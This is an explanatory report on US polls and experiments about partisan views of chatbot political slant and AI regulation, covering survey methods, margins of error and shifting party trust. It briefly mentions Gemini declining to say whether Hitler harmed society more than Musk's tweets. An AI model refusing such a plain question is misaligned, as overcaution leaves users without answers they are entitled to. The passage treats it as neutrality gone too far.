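# What US polls show about partisan views of AI bias and AI regulation

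## What the polls ask and how to read a partisan gap

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject for American pollsters after the chatbot ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Since 2023, pollsters and political scientists have asked people whether AI systems are slanted or unfair and whether government should regulate them, and have usually broken the answers down by party. Many people see a left lean in chatbot answers, and majorities of both Republicans and Democrats want rules for AI. The parties differ over how much regulation they want and whom they trust to carry it out.

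The evidence includes national surveys, polls by advocacy groups such as the AI Policy Institute, and an experiment at Stanford and Dartmouth in which people rated chatbot answers. Much of the confusion in news coverage of this work arises because "bias" and "regulation" mean different things to different respondents.

### Two meanings of "AI bias"

An AI system is politically biased if its output systematically favors one party or ideology. For example, a chatbot might argue more favorably for a Democratic tax plan than for a comparable Republican one. This differs from unfair treatment of groups, in which a system makes worse decisions for people of a certain race, sex or other group, as when a hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men.

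A single event can involve both unfair treatment of groups and political bias. Google's chatbot Gemini once drew historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis, the Founding Fathers and nineteenth-century senators. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes this as a possible overcorrection for racial bias during training. Conservatives took it as proof of a "woke" agenda. An attempt to treat groups more fairly may therefore have led to the best-known complaint about political bias.

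President Trump mixed the two meanings in a December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He complained that state laws make companies "embed ideological bias within models". His example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which the state's legislators had meant as a remedy for bias.

When a poll asks only whether people worry about "bias" in AI, the answers don't distinguish worry about political bias from worry about race or sex bias. Similar answers from both parties are therefore weak evidence that they share the same concerns. Suppose 55% of each party says yes, but 45% of Republicans have politics in mind and 10% have race or sex in mind, while 10% of Democrats have politics in mind and 45% have race or sex in mind. The poll would show no partisan gap, but separate questions about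 the two kinds of bias would each show a gap of 35 points.

Surveys also measure perceived slant, the political lean that readers see in a chatbot's answer. The Brookings researchers instead gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and scored the replies, without asking any readers. The results for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, were inconsistent. It had moved to the right on one quiz since earlier testing, but the other quiz placed it among "establishment liberals". Researchers can't determine from a quiz score what a Republican or a Democrat will notice when reading an answer about abortion or gun laws, or determine a chatbot's score from readers' impressions.

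### Four questions that news reports merge

The claim that Americans want AI regulated can rest on any of four survey questions: whether AI is worrying, whether there should be rules for it, whether government has done too little, and whether people trust government to regulate it well. The partisan gap is the percentage-point difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer, and it varies a great deal across these questions.

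Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI in general. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Pew, a nonpartisan polling organisation, counts independents who lean toward a party with that party. The parties can still differ on narrower worries. In an early 2026 survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 50% of employed Democrats but only 32% of employed Republicans feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI, as reported in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Neither result shows what people want done about AI, since someone can dislike it and still think that regulators would make things worse.

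Whether there should be rules for AI is a policy question, and the answers depend a good deal on the adjective used. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll from April 2025 that asked whether government should "strictly" regulate AI. About 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it should. A respondent who wants a few lightly enforced rules might well say no to that wording and yes to a milder one.

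When a poll asks whether government has done too little to regulate AI, the answer depends partly on what respondents think government has already done. Someone who believes that no AI laws exist may say "too little" while wanting only one or two. Someone who wants far more rules may say "about right" after hearing that a state legislature has just passed some. Answers can also change after a new law or order, even if nobody has changed their mind about what good policy is.

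Republicans are now more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. In a March 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the country to do so, as The Next Web noted. A later Pew chart, based on a February 2026 survey, is titled *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center). The most likely explanation is the change of president in January 2025, since people tend to trust a government run by their own side. A Democrat may therefore want strict rules but have no confidence that this administration will write good ones. The headline "Democrats sceptical of AI regulation" would fairly describe answers to the trust question but would be badly misleading about support for rules.

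### Federal actions behind the answers

Answers to questions about what government has done, or can be trusted to do, depend on when people were interviewed. Four federal actions are important context for the polls of 2025 and 2026. Two of them concern preemption, in which a federal law or order blocks states from making or enforcing their own AI laws.

- 1 July 2025: the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called it a loss for the Silicon Valley leaders and White House officials behind the measure. A Democrat, Maria Cantwell, and a Republican, Marsha Blackburn, sponsored the amendment, and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation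 Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.
- 23 July 2025: Trump signed the order against "woke AI", which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Agencies may buy only those large language models (the systems that power chatbots) whose developers follow principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order covers federal purchasing and leaves the private market alone.
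- 11 December 2025: Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to draw up a list of "onerous" ones. States on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The text in the Federal Register also calls for a bill to preempt conflicting state laws, though not laws on child safety.
- 2 June 2026: Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models, under which developers could give the government access up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

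The Massachusetts poll came before all of these, and Pew's February 2026 survey came after three of them. The December order also changed what respondents might understand by "federal AI regulation". The phrase used to suggest mostly new duties for companies, but it can now equally suggest the "minimally burdensome" national standard that Trump wants in place of stricter state laws. A Republican and a Democrat who both favour a federal framework may therefore have opposite things in mind.

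### Who answered

A probability sample is a random draw from a list that covers nearly everyone. Pew Research Center recruits its panel this way, from residential addresses, and surveys the members repeatedly. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to take online surveys, often for a reward. The pollster then adjusts the results so that the sample resembles the population.

In 2021, Pew compared probability-based panels and opt-in samples with 28 benchmarks from government data, using 29,937 interviews across six samples. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from "bogus respondents", who say yes to almost anything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions. Such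 respondents can inflate support in polls on AI rules, where yes usually means support. If true support were 70% among Democrats and 50% among Republicans, and 8% of each party's respondents said yes regardless, the poll would record about 72% and 54%, narrowing the gap from 20 points to about 18.

Pollsters disagree about how broadly this lesson applies. *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble* (Bilgen and Dutwin, 2026) argues that AI programs posing as people have made opt-in surveys even worse. Bilgen and Dutwin work for NORC, a research organisation that sells access to a probability panel. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) replies that only 2–3% of people now respond to a typical probability survey. Those few may differ from everyone else in ways that random selection cannot correct. The paper adds that Pew's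 three opt-in samples used simple quotas and did not follow the best current practice. Enns and Marshall work for a firm that sells both probability and opt-in surveys.

Their strongest evidence is from elections. All 81 probability polls that Enns and a colleague examined from the last two months of the 2020 campaign overestimated Joe Biden's vote share. In 2024 neither kind of sample had a clear advantage. A probability sample is still the better default for questions about AI, where the results can't be checked against an election, but it is a weaker guarantee of accuracy than it was in the 1990s. Another reason for caution with opt-in polls is that a partisan gap is an association between party and opinion, and a review by the polling firm Langer Research Associates (2026) lists several studies in which associations differed between the two kinds of sample.

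Pollsters also survey different populations. Pew surveys all adults, while advocacy groups often prefer registered voters or likely voters, whom they identify by predicting who will turn out. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) found that 71% of registered voters thought AI "concerning" or "a big threat". When the institute asked young adults the same question in 2024, 55% gave one of those answers. The increase may partly reflect the difference between the two samples rather than growing alarm, and Toscano and Stone caution against making much of the comparison.

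The size of a partisan gap can also depend on who counts as a Republican or a Democrat. In the first half of 2026, 28% of adults called themselves Republicans and 29% Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)*. Adding independents who lean toward a party raises the shares to 43% and 47%. Pew includes these leaners because their views are mostly similar to those of people who identify with the party. A pollster who counts them as independents compares smaller and probably more committed groups, and may well find a wider gap from the same interviews.

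As a last adjustment, pollsters weight the answers, counting some more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and race. Pew also weights by party, which gives each party its proper share of the sample but cannot ensure that the Republicans who responded think like those who did not. Enns and Marshall point out that weighting can even add error. If the less educated people who take a political survey are unusually interested in politics, giving their answers more weight makes the public look more interested than it is.

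### How large a gap has to be

The margin of error describes how far a poll result may differ from the true figure because of chance in who is sampled. At the usual 95% level, if a pollster repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a share near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of people who answered.

In a poll of 1,000 people that includes 400 Republicans and 400 Democrats, the margin of error for the whole sample is about 3 points, which is the figure that news reports print. The margin for each party is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 400), or about 4.9 points. The gap between the parties has a larger margin than either party's share, because chance can push the two shares in opposite directions. Since the two groups are separate, the margin for the gap is √(4.9² + 4.9²), or about 7 points, so a reported gap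 of 5 points is compatible with no gap.

For election polls, Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* advises doubling the margin to judge one candidate's lead over another. That rule fits two answers from the same people, where a vote more for one candidate is usually a vote less for the other. For a gap between two separate groups of equal size, the margin is about 1.4 times each group's margin.

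Weighting makes every margin of error larger. The Annenberg survey had 1,330 respondents, which gives a margin of 2.7 points by the simple formula, but the published margin was 3.5. If weighting accounts for the difference, it increased the margin by about 30%. The last column of the table applies the same increase to the margin of error for the gap.

| People in each party | Margin for each party | Margin on the gap | With a 30% weighting penalty |
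|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 12.7 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 2,400 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

Few polls about AI survey 2,400 people in each party. In one that did, the margin of error on the gap would fall to about 3 points before weighting, and a 5-point difference would be worth discussing.

Eichen and colleagues wrote of the Massachusetts result that the parties are "of one mind" on AI regulation. Majorities of both parties backed strict regulation, but support was 12 points higher among Democrats. If the April poll had about 1,000 respondents, as the university's July poll did, a gap of that size is probably real. The researchers also found that party made no significant difference after controlling for race, education, ideology and other traits. But ideology is a large part of what separates Republicans from Democrats, so controlling for it necessarily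 removes much of the gap.

Showing that a partisan gap has grown takes even more respondents. If two polls each have 400 respondents per party, the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 10 points, before any increase from weighting, so a change from 5 points to 12 could be noise. Pew Research Center recommends looking for the same movement across a series of polls. For most questions about AI, this isn't possible yet because few pollsters have repeated the same wording often enough.

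## Whether Americans see chatbots as politically biased

When Americans read chatbot answers to contested political questions, they tend to think the answers lean left. Republicans see more of a lean than Democrats do, but many Democrats see one too. The main evidence is *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, an experiment that Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall released in May 2025. News reports usually call it the Stanford study. Few polls ask people directly which way chatbots lean.

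### How the experiment worked

Political quizzes like the ones Brookings used produce a score, but few people ask a chatbot to fill one in. Hall raises this objection in Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), Stanford's own account of the research. The three researchers wanted members of the public to judge answers closer to what an ordinary user would get.

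Researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) quotes one of the questions: "Should the federal minimum wage be significantly increased or remain at its current level?" Others covered gun control, school vouchers, birthright citizenship and whether Russia is an ally. The researchers also asked respondents what else they would ask a chatbot, and added some of their suggestions.

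The researchers then showed people the answers in pairs, without the models' names, so nobody could rate an answer as more biased because it came from Musk's company. Respondents said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias, Grimmer told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*).

The 10,007 participants made 180,126 assessments, an average of 18 each. If the assessments were spread evenly, each model received about 250 on each question, enough to detect a clear slant on a single topic but not a faint one. The Washington Post later called the participants a nationally representative sample, while Shibu describes them as Democrats and Republicans who used AI. If Shibu is right, the results may not hold for adults who avoid chatbots.

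For example, people rated the models' answers on whether to abolish or keep the death penalty. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba was a case for abolition. It said that execution allows no second chance and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and people rated it left-leaning. An answer from Google's Gemini gave strong arguments for both sides and ended by noting that the states remain divided, and people rated it neutral. They rated an answer from Amazon's Nova fairly right-leaning, according to Hall's *AI’s Political Architecture*, an essay on the project.

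### What Republicans and Democrats saw

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw it in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's had the second largest, even though Musk promotes its chatbot, Grok, as an alternative to "woke" AI.

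The "four times" comparison can mislead because Google's average was statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and even a small lean is a large multiple of a number near zero. The scores for individual models are more informative. Fox Business reports an average of −0.17 for OpenAI's o3 and −0.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where negative numbers mean a lean toward Democrats. A score of −0.17 is a real lean, but if left, neutral and right ratings count as −1, 0 and +1, it could come from 35% left ratings, 47% neutral ones and 18% right ones.

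According to the paper's abstract, one widely used model leans left on 24 of the 30 topics. Fox Business reports a left slant on 27 topics for o3, with no perceived slant on the other three. These may well be different models, since OpenAI had released o3 only weeks earlier and only to paying customers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were more mixed, with no slant on 21 topics, a left slant on six and a right slant on three.

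In Stanford's summary, DeepSeek's average was also indistinguishable from neutral, which makes two companies with neutral averages, yet Democrats saw a slant at all but one company. At least one of the two must therefore have seemed slanted to both parties and still averaged out to neutral. This could happen if Republicans thought its answers leaned left and Democrats thought they leaned right, since opposite ratings cancel and the average hides the disagreement.

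The researchers repeated the ratings with models available by late summer 2025. Grok was rated the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant. Republicans again saw the most slant, but Democrats also saw a left slant in three of the five models. The May ranking averaged all of a company's models, while the later one compared individual models, some of them new, so Grok's move from second to first doesn't show that its answers had shifted left.

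### The neutrality prompt

The researchers also tested a neutrality prompt, which told chatbots to answer political questions without taking a side. With the prompt, the models used words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides" more often, and people saw less slant in their answers. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, according to *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, from the Polarization Research Lab, the Dartmouth group that Westwood directs.

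It is less certain that reducing slant would make people use chatbots more. One version of the abstract says users in general reported more interest in using the models, while a fuller version limits this finding to Republicans and describes the increase as modest. The narrower version is safer to quote. Even then, people only reported their interest, and nobody tracked whether they went on to use the models more.

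In the rerun, Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to unslanted answers. Hall takes this as evidence that Americans don't want chatbots to echo their own politics. Among slanted answers, partisans preferred those that favored their own side. But this comparison relies on the slant that raters saw in the answers, and someone who likes an answer may call it unslanted for that reason. The neutrality prompt is better evidence because the researchers changed the answers and then measured the reaction.

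The models could produce more neutral text when prompted, but they were poor at predicting which answers people would find slanted. Hall therefore objects to companies using their own models to grade political bias, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

### What the ratings leave open

Perceived slant can come from the reader as well as the text. Hall concedes that people may find a wrong answer neutral or a correct one biased. To reduce this problem, the researchers chose questions that depend mainly on values. People can agree on the facts about executions, for example, and still disagree about whether the state should carry them out. The researchers doubt that people were mistaking facts for political bias, because independents and members of both parties saw slant.

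This choice makes the results easier to interpret but narrows what they cover. For example, they don't show how people would rate an answer about vaccine safety, where one side of a political argument may have most of the evidence. Hall and his co-authors plan to test questions with clear factual answers, and he suspects that a purely factual tone may itself seem biased. Neutrality can also go too far, as it did in February 2024 when Gemini declined to say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Musk's tweets had.

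Rating answers on request is also quite different from noticing slant in daily use. The researchers' first question mentioned bias, and people saw two answers side by side. An ordinary user sees one answer, knows which company made the chatbot and may not be thinking about bias. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, worries that users miss the slant. It cites October 2025 interviews by the Center for News, Technology and Innovation, in which chatbot users said they generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media. The interviews don't show how those users would rate a chatbot's answer on gun control.

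In March 2026, 56% of US adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, according to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026). In a Change Research poll that May, only 15% of registered voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, though *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) notes that many more will see AI summaries in Google searches.

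OpenAI responded to the May study by citing its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave, under which ChatGPT should take an objective point of view on politics. A spokesperson told Fox Business that ChatGPT is meant to help people learn, "not to push particular viewpoints", and that users can customise it. The researchers replied that they had measured how people perceive the models' default answers, regardless of the company's motives, and that customisation could create echo chambers. Both sides can be right, since a company may aim for neutrality and still release a model whose answers look slanted to most readers.

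Grimmer does not think these findings justify regulation. He told Fox Business that it was far too early to say what an overarching regulation would look like, and that rules could stifle a young industry. The experiment did not ask respondents about regulation.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the study's questions to six newer models for *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). A reporter, rather than the public, marked each answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. As a check, the Post asked every question five times and had an AI model classify the answers. Its classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

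OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the other models' shares: 70% for DeepSeek, 50% for Arya (a chatbot that the right-wing site Gab built on "conservative principles"), 43% for Anthropic's Claude, 40% for Grok and 7% for Gemini. Gemini's other answers all gave both sides.

The ordering in these figures is similar to that of the 2025 ratings at the extremes. But the figures may not confirm those ratings, because the Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. Anthropic's spokesperson also made this point, saying that Claude normally has more space for context. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings.

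A critic repeated the test online and got results similar to the Post's when using the same instructions. Without the word limit, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 62%, and without any of the instructions it fell to 34%. Claude's share fell from 38% to 17% and then to 9%. When the critic also dropped questions on which few Republicans hold the supposedly right-leaning view, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, the share fell to 16% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude.

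About two-thirds of GPT-5.5's answers were still at least slightly left of centre under a stricter scoring method that also counted framing and final recommendations. AI models did this scoring, with human spot checks, so it doesn't show what the public would have noticed.

Part of the critique also applies to the 2025 experiment, which used the Post's instructions with a longer word limit. Both had the models write an untitled "essay" at a ninth-grade level without using the first person. The critic suspected that the word "essay" in the instructions encouraged one-sided arguments, though the evidence was within the margin of error. People in the 2025 experiment may therefore have rated answers somewhat more one-sided than ordinary users receive.

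### Polls that ask people directly

Few national polls have included a direct question about whether chatbots favour liberals or conservatives, and fewer still have results by party. The 2026 survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers AI's effects on 13 areas of life, from jobs to children's safety, but has no question about chatbots' politics. In one poll that did include such a question, conducted for the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, about half of voters thought AI tools were biased, and 40% of that half thought the bias was liberal. That is about a fifth of all voters, far fewer than one might expect from the experiment. Many people may have no opinion about a chatbot's political lean until they read one of its answers.

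Other polls use words that are close to "politically biased" but mean something else. Verasight, a survey firm, asked 1,000 adults in June 2025 whether they would describe generative AI as a "neutral" tool. According to Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral*, 39% said no, 35% said yes and 26% were unsure. The margin of error was 3.8 points, so the first two groups are effectively tied. The "no" option was that AI "comes with a set of assumptions" however people use it, so a respondent could choose it while thinking of racial bias, Western values or commercial motives. The "yes" option was that everything depends on how people use the tool, which is a claim about responsibility as much as about politics.

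The closest party comparison comes from a June 2026 survey of 2,585 voters, which asked about trust in AI to give accurate and unbiased information on politics and current events. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that 57% had little or no trust, while 39% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats trusted AI "a great deal". Given the overall distrust, the party figures probably combine everyone who expressed some trust. The 5-point gap is barely larger than its margin of error of about 4 points, and weighting would probably erase the difference. Still, Republicans were certainly not much more distrustful than Democrats, even though they had seen more left slant in the experiment. The question was partly about accuracy, and Democrats may distrust AI for reasons unrelated to a liberal lean.

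Older poll questions were only about accuracy. Fortune (2024) reported on an AP-NORC and USAFacts survey in which about two-thirds of adults had little or no confidence that AI chatbots and search results provide reliable and factual information. Respondents could have given that answer because they expected factual errors, such as a wrong polling date, or because they thought chatbots favored Democrats.

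### Whether a reputation for bias matters

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, political scientists at Leiden University, asked Americans about ChatGPT's political lean and tested what happens when people hear that it leans against them. They recruited 2,144 people from an opt-in platform, with quotas for party, age and sex. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants discussed one such belief over three rounds with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their minds without making up evidence.

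Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. The control group received no information, and a second group read a general warning that AI can be biased. In the third group, Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data had a liberal skew, and Democrats read that it had a conservative one. The fourth group read the same warning as the third, along with facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

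In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 among people who got the strongest warning, so that warning reduced persuasion by about 28% (95% confidence interval: 16% to 40%). The milder partisan warning reduced it by 23%. The general warning made no detectable difference, which suggests that people react to a chatbot being on the other political side and not just to its being imperfect. People who got the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more.

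After the conversation, the researchers asked everyone whether ChatGPT had a left-wing bias, a right-wing bias or neither. In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it was biased against their party. The partisan difference ran in the same direction in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's ratings. But most people in the control group had no strong view, and the comparison leaves out those who answered "don't know".

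After the partisan warnings, both Democrats and Republicans saw more bias, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. The warnings also made ChatGPT less persuasive, by about as much among Democrats as among Republicans. Democrats in the 2025 experiment had generally seen a left lean in chatbot answers, but in this one, a paragraph about conservative training data made Democrats more suspicious that ChatGPT leaned right. Participants had a single short conversation with one model, so the effect may fade with regular use, or grow if people hear the same accusation from politicians every week.

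## National surveys on AI fairness, concern and regulation

Large national surveys ask people about AI in general, without showing them any chatbot answers. Few Americans fully trust AI to be fair. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats a few years earlier, but in 2025 the two parties were equally worried. Confidence in the government has changed the most. In 2024 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt that the government could regulate AI effectively, but by early 2026 Democrats were more likely to doubt it.

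### Trust in AI to be fair

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 2% of adults "fully" trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, 29% trusted it somewhat and 60% distrusted it, according to Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in technology. According to Candid, 3,128 adults answered online in April and May.

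Because Gallup asked about decisions, respondents may have thought more about loans and job applications than about a chatbot's answer on gun control. Gallup's article doesn't break down the answers by party.

Trust was higher, at 46%, among people who use AI. This may be because people who trusted AI to begin with were quicker to try it. Later Gallup research suggests that familiarity with AI doesn't increase trust. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* reports that use of AI and self-reported knowledge of it both increased significantly over the following year, but *Americans Cool Toward AI*, from a separate Gallup project with Bentley University, found people less likely than in past years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

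*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) presents Pew's main evidence on fairness, from an August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults. In the survey, 55% were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. Pew also asked how well the people who design AI take various groups' experiences and views into account. Forty percent said they do this at least somewhat well for White adults, compared with 25% for Asian adults, 19% for Black adults and 17% for Hispanic adults. The figures were 42% for men and 27% for women. About four in ten respondents were unsure about each group.

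*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same study, explains that Pew chose race, ethnicity and gender because they feature in prominent examples of AI bias, and that it had no room to ask about other groups. Pew didn't ask whether designers take conservatives' or liberals' views into account, which would have linked its work on fairness to the experiments on perceived slant. The chapter reports differences by gender on these questions but none by party.

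Republicans and Democrats report similar levels of trust in information generated by AI. In March 2026, 29% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats said they could "hardly ever" trust it, while 19% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats said they could trust it most or almost all of the time, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Republicans saw more left slant when they rated chatbot answers, but they aren't notably more distrustful of AI information in general than Democrats are.

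### Which party worries more

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in both 2021 and 2023 (Tech Brew, 2025). The concerned share of Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, while the concerned share of Republicans fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025. The June 2025 survey included 5,023 adults, enough to rule out a large gap between the parties in either direction.

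The national figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023 because the parties moved in opposite directions. Three-quarters of the Democrats' increase came before 2024, under Joe Biden, so that part can't have been a reaction to Trump's return.

The newest figure in the series is 52%, from June 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) focuses on differences by age, and results from other polls are mixed on whether Democrats and Republicans still give similar answers. In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 49% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI. Including those who were "somewhat concerned" raises the shares to 89% and 78%, which narrows the gap from 21 points to 11. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in June and July about AI's likely impact on the country over ten years, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans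 expected it to be negative, a difference within the margin of error.

Part of the disagreement is about how strongly people worry. Pew asks people to weigh their concern against their excitement, so someone who is mildly worried and not at all excited gives the same answer as someone who is frightened. Democrats may be no more likely than Republicans to be more concerned than excited, but the Democrats who are concerned may feel it more strongly.

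The partisan gap also varies between polls on the speed of AI development. In late May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC (AP-NORC) found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing "too fast". Among all adults, 64% said so, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

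Between the two polls, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump opposed one, citing competition with China. Some Republicans may have followed him, but this is only a plausible guess because different pollsters ran the polls and worded their questions slightly differently. Repeating either poll's question would give much better evidence.

### The reversal in confidence

In August 2024, Pew found that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, the figures were 61% and 74%, according to a Pew survey of 5,119 adults reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Republicans went from 16 points more sceptical than Democrats to 13 points less sceptical, a swing of 29 points. With samples of this size, chance could explain a swing of only about 5 points, even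 after allowing for weighting.

The total rose only from 62% to 67%. The national figure alone shows a slight loss of confidence but not the reversal.

In Pew's March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, taken about nine weeks after Trump returned to office, 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans distrusted the United States to regulate AI. Democrats therefore probably overtook Republicans in distrust during the seven months after August 2024, which included the election and the inauguration.

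The date is slightly uncertain because the March survey asked about trust in "the U.S.", while the other two asked about confidence in the US government. Some Republicans may have answered the March question out of national pride. For the same reason, the fall in Republicans' lack of confidence from one survey to the next can't be read as a steady trend. Only the 2024 and 2026 figures are directly comparable.

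### Why confidence reversed

The change of president is still the best explanation, since the two parties moved in opposite directions soon after Trump replaced Biden. In the March 2025 survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, far more than trusted the United States, so they had not lost faith in regulators everywhere. Only a third of Republicans trusted the EU.

The parties also differ far more on a question that names the president than on one that doesn't. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reported whether people thought Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, a gap of 65 points. In the same survey, the parties were 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The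 65-point gap was still the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

People may also be judging policy. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI risks in January 2025 and later tried to block state AI laws, so a Democrat who wants strict rules has reasons for doubt beyond party loyalty. Policy can't be the whole explanation, because the parties had already changed places by March 2025, before most of Trump's actions on AI. But it may explain why Democrats moved by 20 points and Republicans by only 9. Many Republicans also want more regulation, and a president who prefers light regulation gives them little reason for confidence.

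A third explanation is that Republicans and Democrats have come to feel differently about the AI industry. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. By February 2026, it was 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center. No party runs these companies, so loyalty to a president doesn't directly explain the change.

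Partisan views of AI companies may depend partly on whether people associate the companies with Trump. In the Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios reports that the gap was only 1 point for Anthropic, which had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This is consistent with people judging companies by their relations with the White House. But Anthropic is also less familiar, and people have less reason to divide by party over a company they hardly know. In Pew's February survey, 6% of adults used its chatbot, Claude, while 44% used ChatGPT.

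The swing on companies was 13 points, compared with 29 points on government. If the company figures reflect a general change in how each party feels about AI, that change could explain some of the reversal, but less than half. The president remains the most likely cause of the rest.

The 2026 midterms offer a test, because Democrats won control of Congress while Trump kept the White House (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026, *In Wake of Democrats’ Midterm Victory*). If people respond to the president alone, the share of Democrats who lack confidence should stay near 74% once the new Congress sits, but it should fall if they respond to whichever party has power in any branch. The test is only partial because a Democratic Congress might also pass AI laws, and then policy would have changed along with control.

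A pollster could get a clearer answer sooner by randomly assigning respondents to rate "the Trump administration", "Congress" or an independent agency as a regulator of AI. If the president is the cause, the partisan gap should be widest among those rating the Trump administration and much narrower among those rating the independent agency. The strongest test would be a Democratic presidency, when the two parties should switch positions again.

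### Distrust of the regulator and demand for rules

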